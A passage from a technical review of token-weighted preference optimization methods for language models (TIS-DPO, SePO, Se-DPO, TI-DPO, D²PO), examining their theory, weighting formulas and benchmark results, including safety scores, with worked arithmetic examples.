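The theorem does not support that conclusion, because the actual noise can be anywhere below the upper limit, however loose that limit is. Suppose every chosen response has five tokens with reward 1 and five with reward 0, while every rejected response has five with reward 0.6 and five with reward 0. The chosen response then always has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3, yet the full version of the bound allows noise in up to 56% of pairs. The proof also uses McDiarmid's inequality, which requires independent token rewards, but successive words in a text are rarely independent.

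Nor would the ideal dataset tighten the bound. The bound depends on the range of possible rewards, whereas the ideal dataset fixes their mean. Dividing by $w$ makes some tokens rarer but removes none, so the range stays the same. (The sentence after the theorem also reverses the role of the difference in averages, claiming that a larger difference means more noise. In the formula, a larger difference means a smaller bound.)

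Liu and colleagues tested the effect of noise directly by swapping the labels in 20% of the training pairs. The share of safe answers fell by 9.2 points for DPO, from 74.4% to 65.2%, but by only 3.5 to 4.9 points for the two versions of TIS-DPO that train separate contrastive models. This experiment is more informative about noise than the theorem, and it supports the claim that TIS-DPO tolerates bad labels.

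### From a log-ratio to a weight

In practice the token rewards are unknown. TIS-DPO estimates them with two contrastive models, $\pi^+$, which inclines toward preferred text, and $\pi^-$, which inclines toward dispreferred text:

$$w_t = k \exp\!\left(\mu \cdot \operatorname{clamp}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid c_t)},\, L,\, U\right)\right).$$

The clamp replaces values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. The paper sets $L=-0.5$, $U=1.5$ and $k=1$, with $\mu=1$ for chosen responses and $\mu=-1$ for rejected ones. Within the limits, a chosen token's weight is therefore $\pi^+/\pi^-$, and a rejected token's weight is $\pi^-/\pi^+$.

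| Response | Lowest weight | Weight when the models agree | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | $e^{-0.5}$ = 0.61 | 1 | $e^{1.5}$ = 4.48 |
| Rejected | $e^{-1.5}$ = 0.22 | 1 | $e^{0.5}$ = 1.65 |

The limits affect the two responses differently. An especially good token in a chosen response can count almost 4.5 times as much as in standard DPO, but an especially bad token in a rejected response can count at most 1.65 times as much. The penalty on a good token in a rejected response can fall by nearly four fifths. These settings therefore strengthen the reinforcement and protection of good tokens more than the punishment of bad ones.

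The eggs example shows the effect on a mistake. Suppose $\pi^+$ is the optimal policy for the judge who reads the final count, and $\pi^-$ is optimal for the opposite judge, who wants the count to be wrong. With the same assumptions as before, the probabilities and weights are:

| Token in the rejected response | Reference model | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | $\log \pi^+/\pi^-$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
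| First "14" | 0.010 | 0.0018 | 0.063 | −3.55 | 1.65 |
| Second "14" | 0.950 | 0.720 | 0.993 | −0.32 | 1.38 |
| Any other token | same in all three | same in all three | same in all three | 0 | 1 |

Unlike surprisal, the log-ratio registers the second 14. Its score for the first 14 is eleven times as high, but the clamp reduces this to a 20% difference in weight. Without the clamp, the first 14 would have a weight of about 35.

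Liu and colleagues introduced the clamp because importance sampling with extreme weights is unstable. In their tests, widening the limits to −4 and 8, which allows weights of nearly 3,000 for chosen tokens, reduced the share of safe answers from 96.7% to 91.8%. Halving or doubling $k$ or the size of $\mu$ changed that share by at most 1.5 points.

### Three ways to build the contrastive models

The version that takes the least compute needs no extra training. It runs one model with two instructions, for example to be a harmless assistant that refuses dangerous requests and to be a harmful assistant that answers any question. The log-ratio then measures how much the instruction changes each token's probability.

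Another version fine-tunes one copy of the model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The log-ratio then estimates how much more typical a token is of chosen responses than of rejected ones. Features common to both sets, such as a standard greeting, cancel out in the ratio. The advantage identity does not strictly apply, because neither copy has learned from comparisons between responses.

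The most thorough version trains both models with DPO, $\pi^+$ on the original pairs and $\pi^-$ on the same pairs with the labels swapped. This comes closest to the theory because each model's log-ratio then approximates an advantage, under the judge's reward for $\pi^+$ and under its opposite for $\pi^-$.

Liu and colleagues tested all three with LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH. They gave the trained models prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and used the classifier Llama Guard to label each answer as safe or unsafe.

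| Method | LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2-7B, Anthropic-HH | Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B, Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
| TIS-DPO with prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
| TIS-DPO with fine-tuning | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO with DPO | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

The two versions with trained models produced far safer answers than DPO, with about the same helpfulness scores. For LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness scores from a reward model were 7.9 for DPO, 7.8 with fine-tuned contrastive models and 8.0 with DPO-trained ones. GPT-4 preferred the DPO-based version to plain DPO in 79.3% of comparisons. The DPO-based version also improved results beyond safety. On UltraFeedback, which includes reasoning and mathematics, it gave a Llama-3-8B model a score of 7.3 out of 10 on the MT-Bench questions,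 against 6.6 with DPO.

Training two extra models roughly triples the computation. To check whether this explains the gain, Liu and colleagues trained plain DPO for three epochs (passes through the data) and TIS-DPO for one. DPO reached 79.8% safe answers, well below the 89.6% and 96.7% for the two versions of TIS-DPO. Random weights performed much worse than both versions, so the gain does not come from unequal weighting alone.

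Some of the reported numbers should be read with caution. The text gives safety improvements of 26.1% and 20.0% over the best earlier method for the fine-tuning and DPO versions. In the table, the best earlier method for LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF is KTO, another alternative to standard preference training, at 79.8%, which makes the gains 9.8 and 16.9 points. The prompt-based scores for LLaMA2-7B also match those of TDPO, another baseline, on both datasets for every measure except the GPT-4 win rate, possibly because of a copying error. The Mistral results still suggest the same conclusion about prompts, because the prompt-based version did slightly worse than DPO there.

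Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of prompting to a mismatch between the model and the text it scores, since other models or people wrote the responses in these datasets. When they had the model generate the response pairs using the same contrasting instructions, the prompt-based version reached 68.3% safe answers, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for the DPO-based version. Prompting evidently works better for scoring text that resembles the model's own.

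They also asked GPT-4 to name the words that made a response harmless and checked how TIS-DPO had ranked them. On average, these words ranked above 88% of the response's tokens with the DPO-based weights, 78% with the fine-tuning weights and 69% with the prompt-based weights. Words picked at random would average about 50%. The order matches the training results, but GPT-4's list is one model's judgment, made without changing any words to see the effect.

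### SePO: one small model selects the tokens

Other methods contrast different pairs of models. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced cDPO, which Huang and colleagues group with TIS-DPO and SePO. All three methods estimate token importance from differences between models' probabilities, and Huang and colleagues object to the resources needed to train extra models for this.

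*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (SePO; Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a second model on dispreferred text. It trains a small "oracle" model with DPO and scores each token by $\log(\pi_{\text{oracle}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before DPO training. This is the same ratio as in the advantage identity. (This is a different team from the one behind Token-Importance Guided DPO.)

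TIS-DPO keeps every token and varies its weight, while SePO trains only on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in a chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in a rejected one. The selected tokens all count equally. Like ConfPO, SePO trains the policy on their average log-probability, without a reference model.

An analysis in which GPT-4 assigned rewards to the tokens of 1,000 samples from an instruction dataset motivated this choice. In the chosen responses, the top 35.6% of tokens held 80% of the reward. But a fixed share fits individual responses badly. SePO must select three of the ten tokens in the eggs response, so even a perfect oracle would select both 14s and one token that does not matter. In a 300-token response with one wrong date, it must select 90 tokens.

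Because the oracle only ranks tokens, it can be much smaller than the policy. In the main experiments, oracles with about a billion parameters selected tokens for policies with up to 13 billion. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 12.8 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
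| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 7.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 13.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |

SePO also had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard for all five policies, by 0.6 to 1.0 points over the best rival. If each of the 500 prompts is an independent win or loss, a win rate of 15% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the lead's consistency is stronger evidence than its size. SePO led less consistently in raw AlpacaEval win rates, where SimPO was ahead on TinyLLaMA and LLaMA2-Chat 7B. In mathematics and coding, SePO was best in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning.

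SePO's lead over SimPO may come largely from differences other than token selection. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens selected in both responses from 10% to 50% for LLaMA2-Chat 7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.4 to 14.8. It then stayed near 14.7 as they raised the share to 90%. Selection therefore reduces the number of tokens needed, but SePO keeps most of its lead over SimPO, which scored 13.6, when almost every token is included in the loss.

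The quality of the oracle matters, however. When Yang and colleagues trained it on less than 40% of the preference data, the TinyLLaMA policy ended up worse than before training. For larger policies this threshold was higher, at 50% for LLaMA2-Chat 7B and 70% for the 13B model. A larger oracle also helped, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia oracle producing a policy 9.15 points better than a 70-million-parameter one did. The smaller oracle's scores bunched together in a bell curve and barely separated one token from another.

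These results also limit the reach of a theorem in the paper that an oracle trained on a random subset underestimates the full-data reward on average. The proof assumes that the policies trained on such subsets average out to the policy trained on all the data. Random sampling does not guarantee this, because a trained model does not depend on its data in a simple additive way. SePO also needs a correct ranking of tokens within a response, which an underestimate of the total reward does not ensure.

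Token selection helped most clearly when the preference data were poor. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat 13B on Anthropic-HH, an older dataset with weaker responses. DPO lowered the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, and the other methods that used all tokens also lowered it. SePO raised it to 13.6%.

### Se-DPO: credit that changes during training

TIS-DPO and SePO both compute their scores before training the policy and then keep them fixed. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue in *Se-DPO* that such scores go out of date. They tracked the log-ratios through a standard DPO run and found that the tokens with the largest values early in training overlapped by only 56% with those at the end.

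Se-DPO therefore takes the score from the policy itself. At each step it computes the implicit reward of each token, $\hat r_t = \beta \ell_t$, and passes its absolute value to a small neural network together with the reference model's entropy at that position. The network outputs a weight, which Zhao and colleagues call "credit", and the method rescales the weights to average 1 within each response. DPO already runs both models on every batch, so the weighting adds little computation. The log-ratios $\ell_t$ all start at zero, so the first 4% of training uses uniform weights.

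The choice of inputs comes from a signal-to-noise argument. Suppose each $\hat r_t$ equals a true token reward $r_t$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weighted sum then has noise variance $\sum_t w_t^2 \sigma_t^2$. Minimizing this while holding the total signal $\sum_t w_t |r_t|$ constant gives

$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Doubling a token's reward doubles its weight, and doubling its noise variance halves it. Zhao and colleagues replace the unknown true reward with the current implicit reward, and the noise with entropy, since a log-ratio is less stable where the reference model is uncertain. To check the use of entropy, they measured how much each token's implicit reward varied over the later half of training and found that this variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with entropy. But the implicit reward may also vary because the policy is learning,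 and the measurement does not separate this from noise.

This argument conflicts with the case for forking tokens, since the formula gives less weight to the high-entropy positions that Wang and colleagues favoured, though they worked with reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, the formula, a fixed ratio of reward to entropy, showed no consistent improvement over using either input alone, so they let a network learn how to combine them.

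Taking the absolute value discards the sign, which TIS-DPO uses. If a chosen response contains a token that $\pi^-$ favours, TIS-DPO lowers that token's weight to as little as 0.61. Se-DPO's absolute value is the same whether the policy has made a token more likely or less likely by a given factor. To the extent that the network follows the formula, Se-DPO also focuses further training on the tokens whose probabilities have already changed most, whether or not those early changes were right.

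Zhao and colleagues also interpret the weights in a way that contradicts their formula for the reward. They describe high credit as freedom to drift further from the reference model at that token. But in the formula, a weaker penalty on drift makes the factor in front of the log-ratio smaller, so high credit means less freedom to drift. Huang and colleagues, who derive a similar weighted loss, correctly state that heavier tokens carry a stronger penalty for drift. The loss that Se-DPO minimizes is still well defined, but it does not follow from the theory offered for it.

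In the experiments, a reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, judged and labelled pairs of the model's own responses. The table shows results for DPO and then Se-DPO. AlpacaEval figures are raw win rates, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. For the two smaller models, Se-DPO trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Model and judge | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 47.2 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 8.0 → 7.4 |
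| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 34.2 | 23.2 → 28.8 | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 44.4 | 26.4 → 29.6 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are large, and Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage on Llama-3-8B remains after correcting for longer answers. The MT-Bench scores are harder to explain. Llama-3-8B scored 7.9 before any preference training and lower after Se-DPO, with both judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest that winning comparisons is different from earning high ratings, but they do not settle the question.

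To show that credit should change during training, the Se-DPO paper compares Se-DPO with a version that computes the weights once and freezes them. With ArmoRM as the judge, the frozen version won 41.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons on Llama-3-8B, barely more than DPO and far below Se-DPO's 50.6%. But the frozen weights were computed at the end of the uniform phase, when the policy had learned very little, so the comparison shows that early log-ratios make poor weights. It does not test fixed weights taken from models that have finished training, which TIS-DPO and SePO use.

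The length of the uniform phase also had an erratic effect. On Llama-3.2-3B, the Arena-Hard win rate was 22.1% without a uniform phase, 28.8% when it lasted for 4% of training, 22.8% at 20% and 25.2% at 50%. Plain DPO, which weights tokens uniformly throughout training, scored 23.2%, higher than two of the four settings. If changing credit were the main source of the gain, starting it at 20% should have preserved more of the benefit than starting it at 50%.

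## Why can a probability ratio miss what the judge cared about?

Yang and colleagues, who proposed Token-Importance Guided DPO (TI-DPO), score tokens with gradients partly because they distrust probability ratios. They call TIS-DPO's weights "biased probability proxies" and argue that such weights go wrong when the contrastive models "produce inconsistent outputs" or miss subtle aspects of what people prefer.

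A weight is biased if it errs in the same direction for some recognizable kind of token. Showing bias requires a standard for the correct weights, and Yang and colleagues do not apply one to TIS-DPO. Their theorems compare TI-DPO only with standard DPO, and their appendix correlates only TI-DPO's weights with accuracy. Averaged over six benchmarks and three base models, models trained with TI-DPO score 62.3 and those trained with TIS-DPO score 61.1, though TIS-DPO is half a point ahead on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But TI-DPO also adds a second term to the loss, so its 1.2-point lead may not come from its weights. The results for individual base models omit TIS-DPO, so they don't show whether the lead holds for each one.

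Yang and colleagues also criticize "overly simplified weighting schemes" and cite cDPO as their example. But cDPO also compares the probabilities of two models, so both complaints apply to the same family of methods.

The method uses disagreement between the contrastive models as its signal, so disagreement is not in itself a fault. If the two models agreed on every token, every weight would be 1. The objection holds when the models disagree for reasons unrelated to the judge, or when they agree on a token that the judge cared about. Both can happen, in large part because of how the ratio is calculated.

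### One verdict, many divisions

A preference label constrains only the difference between the total rewards of two responses. Suppose the judge who reads only the final count of eggs gives the chosen response a total reward of 0 and the rejected response −1. The probability of preferring the chosen response is then $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73, no matter how the lost point is divided among the rejected response's ten tokens.

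| Division of the lost point | First "14" | Second "14" | Each of the other eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the count | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| All on the product | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared between the two numbers | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Spread evenly | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

More data do not settle the matter, as the earlier example of the refunded point showed.

There is a good reply to this. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1 at every position, and this requirement removes the remaining freedom. Suppose we again add $\Phi(cv)-\Phi(c)$ to each token's reward, with $\Phi$ zero at the end of the response. From context $c$ onwards, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(c)$, so the value of the context becomes $V(c)-\Phi(c)$. The advantage is then

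$$r(c,v)+\Phi(cv)-\Phi(c)+\big[V(cv)-\Phi(cv)\big]-\big[V(c)-\Phi(c)\big] = r(c,v)+V(cv)-V(c),$$

the same as before. All these divisions therefore lead to the same optimal policy and the same log-ratios. Liu and colleagues use a similar cancellation to rewrite the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of advantages. The values of neighbouring contexts cancel, which leaves only the value of the prompt, and both responses share the prompt.

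The ratio of an ideal DPO model's token probabilities to its reference model's divides the judge's score among tokens according to their advantage. The advantage depends on the models' predictions as well as the judge's preferences, so it can differ greatly from counterfactual importance.

This judge would reject the chosen response, "Certainly. 3 × 4 = 12, so 12 eggs.", if only the second 12 were changed to 14. But we assumed earlier that the reference model always gives the right count after a right product, so the outcome is certain once the first 12 is in place. The second 12 therefore has an advantage of exactly zero and gets the same weight as the full stop.

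The advantage of the first 12 depends heavily on the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.5 as before, it is 0.008 for a model that multiplies correctly 98% of the time, but it would be 0.54 for one that does so only 20% of the time, even though the response and the judge are the same. The advantage also allows for changes in the later text, whereas people who blame a word often imagine changing only that word.

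The argument for a unique division also applies only to the optimal policy. A real model approaches that policy gradually, and the division shifts as it does. Zhao and colleagues tracked the credit their small network assigned to tokens during a separate Se-DPO run. Of the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in training, only 33.6% were still in the top 20% at the end, compared with 20% for random selection. Some of this change must come from the network itself, which was learning at the same time.

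### Credit goes to the first token that reveals the outcome

The version of TIS-DPO that fine-tunes one model on chosen responses and another on rejected ones gives the log-ratio a simple interpretation. Suppose that both models have learned their data perfectly, and someone picks one of the two sets at random and draws a response from it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this response is a chosen one, given its first $t$ tokens, are

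$$\frac{P(\text{chosen} \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_t)}{P(\text{rejected} \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_t)} = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{\pi^+(y_s \mid c_s)}{\pi^-(y_s \mid c_s)}.$$

Each new token multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so its log-ratio is the change in the log-odds when a reader reaches it. The log-ratio measures how much the token reveals about the verdict beyond what earlier tokens revealed.

The ratio can thus assign credit to an early clue instead of the later cause. The probabilities below for the rejected response are assumed values, and the odds are even before the first 14.

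| Token | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | Odds of "chosen" after this token | Weight in TIS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "14" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 to 4 | 1.65 |
| Second "14" | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 to 4.04 | 1.01 |

The clamp reduces the weight of the first 14 from 4 to 1.65. This judge objects to the second 14, but both models assign a high probability to copying a number that has already appeared, so the token adds almost no information. Its weight was 1.38 in the earlier table because the ideal $\pi^+$ there had learned to abandon the wrong product 28% of the time, whereas these two models copy about equally often.

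Word order also matters. If the response had been "14 eggs, because 3 × 4 = 14", the count would have received most of the credit because it came first. The multiplication would then have had a weight near 1, even for a teacher who marks only the working.

The same effect should be larger in safety data, because the first few words often reveal whether a response will comply with a dangerous request. Liu and colleagues give two responses to a question about using hacked customer data for marketing. The chosen response begins "It is unethical" and the rejected one begins "One strategy to do this". A reader can guess from these openings which response was chosen, but a judge would presumably object more to the advice that follows, such as replacing customers' names with pseudonyms.

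In practice, the opening words do not seem to receive all the weight. Liu and colleagues report that the highly weighted words in this pair included those promoting dangerous content in the rejected response and those about safety in the chosen one. Later words can still receive some weight because the opening rarely determines the outcome completely. The evidence again consists of selected examples inspected by eye, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge some noise in the weights.

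### A ceiling on predictable tokens

No probability exceeds 1, so the log-ratio of a token has an upper limit:

$$\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid c_t)} \le -\log \pi^-(y_t \mid c_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's surprisal under $\pi^-$. A token that already has high probability under $\pi^-$ therefore cannot get a high score, no matter how probable it is under $\pi^+$ or how much the judge values it.

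Suppose that $\pi^-$ gives the first 12 in the chosen response a probability of 0.8. This is plausible because responses lose comparisons for many reasons besides arithmetic, so the rejected responses used to train $\pi^-$ will include many correct sums. The weight of the 12 can then be at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. Now suppose that polite openings are more common in chosen responses, so that $\pi^+$ gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.30 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.05. The ratio is 6, which the clamp reduces to the maximum weight of 4.48. The polite opening therefore counts at least about 3.6 times as much as the correct product.

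With TIS-DPO's settings, a chosen token can reach the maximum weight only if $\pi^-$ gives it a probability of 0.22 or less. Rejected tokens have a similar limit. Their weight is $\pi^-/\pi^+$, which cannot exceed $1/\pi^+$, so even a bad token can reach the maximum of 1.65 only if $\pi^+$ gives it a probability of 0.61 or less. The second 14 in the previous table has a probability of 0.97 under $\pi^+$, so its weight could not rise above 1.03 even if $\pi^-$ gave it a probability of 1.

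These limits affect much of ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found an entropy below 0.01 at about half the positions in a model's mathematical answers. When both contrastive models are that certain of the same token, its weight is very close to 1. The contrast stops unusual names from scoring high, but decisive but predictable words, such as the "not" in the sentence about antibiotics, still score low.

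Comparing odds instead of probabilities would remove the ceiling. If $\pi^+$ gives the 12 a probability of 0.99, its odds are 99 to 1 under $\pi^+$ and 4 to 1 under $\pi^-$. The ratio of these odds is about 25, compared with about 8 for "Certainly", so the 12 would rank first. But this example uses assumed numbers, and a ratio of odds no longer estimates an advantage.

### Models that learn the wording along with the preference

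The errors so far would occur even if the contrastive models had learned the preference data perfectly. The best evidence on how well they do learn a judge's preferences comes from tests of DPO's implicit reward, which is a sum of log-ratios. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they asked how well it would generalize to new kinds of data compared with training on an explicit reward function. Their first results suggested little difference, but they called for a more comprehensive study.

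Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind cDPO, compared the implicit reward with explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer that converts the model's internal representation of a response into one number. The team trained both kinds on the same preference pairs, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three datasets, and measured how often each ranked the chosen response above the rejected one.

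On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither the explicit nor the implicit reward model had a clear advantage; the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and its average lead ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points across the nine combinations of model and training data. In one of the exceptions, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Chatbot Arena conversations ranked responses in two of the five datasets about one percentage point more accurately with the implicit reward.

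The weaker ranking also made later training less effective. Lin and colleagues had the same small Gemma model generate new responses, ranked them with one reward or the other, and trained the model on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

To find the cause, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response, assuming that the model's internal representations stay fixed. The explicit reward rises if the other response's representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Two responses with the same meaning but different words can have similar representations, so what the model learns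 from one can carry over to the other.

The implicit reward changes by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the training response and one from the other response. For a training token $a$ and another token $b$, the similarity of their contexts is multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - p(b) - q(a) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities at the positions of $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When the tokens differ, $\rho$ can be negative, especially if each would be likely in the other's place.

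Synonyms meet this condition. In the earlier example, "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore" each have a probability of 0.24 after a comma. If a chosen response contains "so", $\rho$ is about 0.75 for "so" in the same context and about −0.25 for each of the others. The whole gain for "so" comes from losses for words with the same meaning, although the judge may have no preference among them.

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right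 50% of the time, so the implicit models almost always scored the wrong response higher once the wording changed.

That experiment used very few responses, so a model could easily tie its reward to particular words. The effect was smaller with realistic data. The table shows average ranking accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
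|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

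The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, which supports the explanation. It did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. But in Lin and colleagues' experiments, a Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback scored lower with the implicit reward (71.7%) than with the explicit one (83.0%) on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code. The two studies used different models and training settings, and neither explains why the results differ.

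Another possible explanation was that the implicit reward has a harder task, because a model must become more likely to write good responses in order to score them highly. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network once, which are hard to find but easy to check. They found that a model can judge answers well without being able to generate them. The implicit models recognized correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit models, but could not produce a single correct route.

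Later comparisons are less informative. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues the opposite, that explicit reward models perform worse when the data change while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy. The implicit reward necessarily stays aligned with the policy, because it is defined by the policy's own probabilities, but the policy may still disagree with the judge. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model averages 55.4, against 68.0 for an explicit reward model also built on Llama 3.1. Different developers trained the two models on different data, so the gap may have other causes.

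### What this means for token weights

All these tests rank whole responses, not individual token weights. But the implicit reward is the sum of the token log-ratios, so when a paraphrase reverses the ranking, at least some of the log-ratios must be wrong. Even when the total is correct, the log-ratios can contain large errors that cancel, or credit the wrong tokens, as the many ways of dividing the lost point showed.

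TIS-DPO is less exposed to paraphrases than these results may suggest, because it scores the same pairs its contrastive models were trained on. Razin and colleagues' implicit models ranked their original responses perfectly. Even on familiar text, though, the models may separate the two responses by incidental wording, which the weights then reinforce. SePO is more exposed to paraphrases because its oracle can learn from part of the data and then score the rest.

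Using two DPO-trained models does not necessarily cancel this error. If both start from the same model and train on the same pair of responses, but with the labels swapped, their first updates are exact opposites. If the update pushes $\pi^+$ toward "so", it pushes $\pi^-$ away from it, and the log-ratio between them contains the effect twice. The effects cancel only for features that favour neither response.

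Probability ratios are also less reliable on text written by other models or people. To isolate this factor, Lin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had a Llama model write new responses, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward was again less accurate than the explicit one. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the weak results of their prompt-based weights to using a model that has not trained on the responses it scores.

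Liu and colleagues offer as one piece of evidence that the prompts still carry useful information that random weights did far worse, with 21% safe answers against 75.9% for the prompt-based weights. This control is weaker than it looks, because some of the random weights may have trained tokens in the wrong direction. The paper describes them as numbers between the clamp's limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If that is literally true and the numbers were drawn evenly, a quarter of them would be negative. Equal weights are a fairer comparison, and they gave 74.9% safe answers, one point less than the prompt-based weights.

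The other piece of evidence is the prompt-based version's large lead over DPO when the model wrote its own response pairs. But this experiment changed what the labels meant as well as where the text came from. Liu and colleagues used no judge and labelled the response written under the "harmless" instruction as chosen. By the Bayes formula above, the ratio of a model's probabilities under the two instructions gives the odds that a response came from the first instruction. In this dataset, those are also the odds that it was the chosen response, so the prompt-based ratio fits the labels almost by definition. It need not fit a person's labels, because a person may prefer a response for reasons that neither instruction mentions.

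## What do rules based on position, length or overlap assume?

Weights computed from probabilities depend on everything the models have learned, including wording that the judge ignored. Some methods avoid this by using a fixed rule based on a token's position in the response, the lengths of the two responses, or how closely the token matches something in the other response. These rules take little compute and need no second model. Position and length rules also give the same weights throughout training, and they give no extra weight to an unusual name such as Thaddeus for being surprising. But none of these rules use input from the judge, so they give the decisive tokens more weight only if those tokens happen to fit the rule.

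### More weight for early tokens

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, proposed D²PO, a version of DPO in which a token's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each position. If $t$ counts tokens from 0, the weight is

$$w_t = \gamma^t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

They tried several values of $\gamma$ and got the best results with 0.98, which halves the weight about every 34 tokens. Token 200 has about 2% of the first token's weight, and the first 100 tokens of a 300-token response have 87% of the total weight. The eggs responses are too short for the decay to matter much: the first "14" has a weight of 0.92 and the second has 0.87.

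Shao and colleagues based the rule on two observations. They measured the KL divergence between three open models and their DPO-trained versions, which shows how much the models' next-token distributions differ, and found that it was largest at the start of a response and fell along its length. They also found that later tokens have higher probabilities, up to about 0.9. They argue that training therefore has more to gain at the start, and that a better opening helps the rest of the response.

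Both observations are about where a model can change, so they concern training value. DPO with uniform weights already has smaller gradients for tokens the model predicts confidently, and the decay strengthens this tendency.

The argument about foundations has more to do with the judge. If the later text can change, an early token can affect everything after it, but it may not affect anything that matters. For example, "Certainly" comes first in the chosen eggs response but does not affect the count.

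Shao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far a policy trained with decay falls short of the best one. Let $H$ be the length of the response, $R$ the largest possible size of a token's reward, $S$ the sum of the weights, and $D$ the average difference between the two policies' next-token distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is then

$$2R\,\big(H - S + S^2 D\big).$$

A stronger decay makes $S$ smaller, which raises the first part of the limit and lowers the last. They conclude that some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 is always best. If we treat $D$ as fixed, the limit is lowest at $S = 1/(2D)$. With $D = 0.01$, this gives $S = 50$, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.98$ in a long response. But if $D$ is below $1/(2H)$, or 0.0017 for 300 tokens, the limit is lowest with no decay. The derivation also allows any token rewards between $-R$ and $R$, so it provides no evidence that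 judges care more about openings.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Shao and colleagues had three models write responses to UltraFeedback prompts, used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, DPO → D²PO | Arena-Hard, DPO → D²PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.6 → 53.5 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
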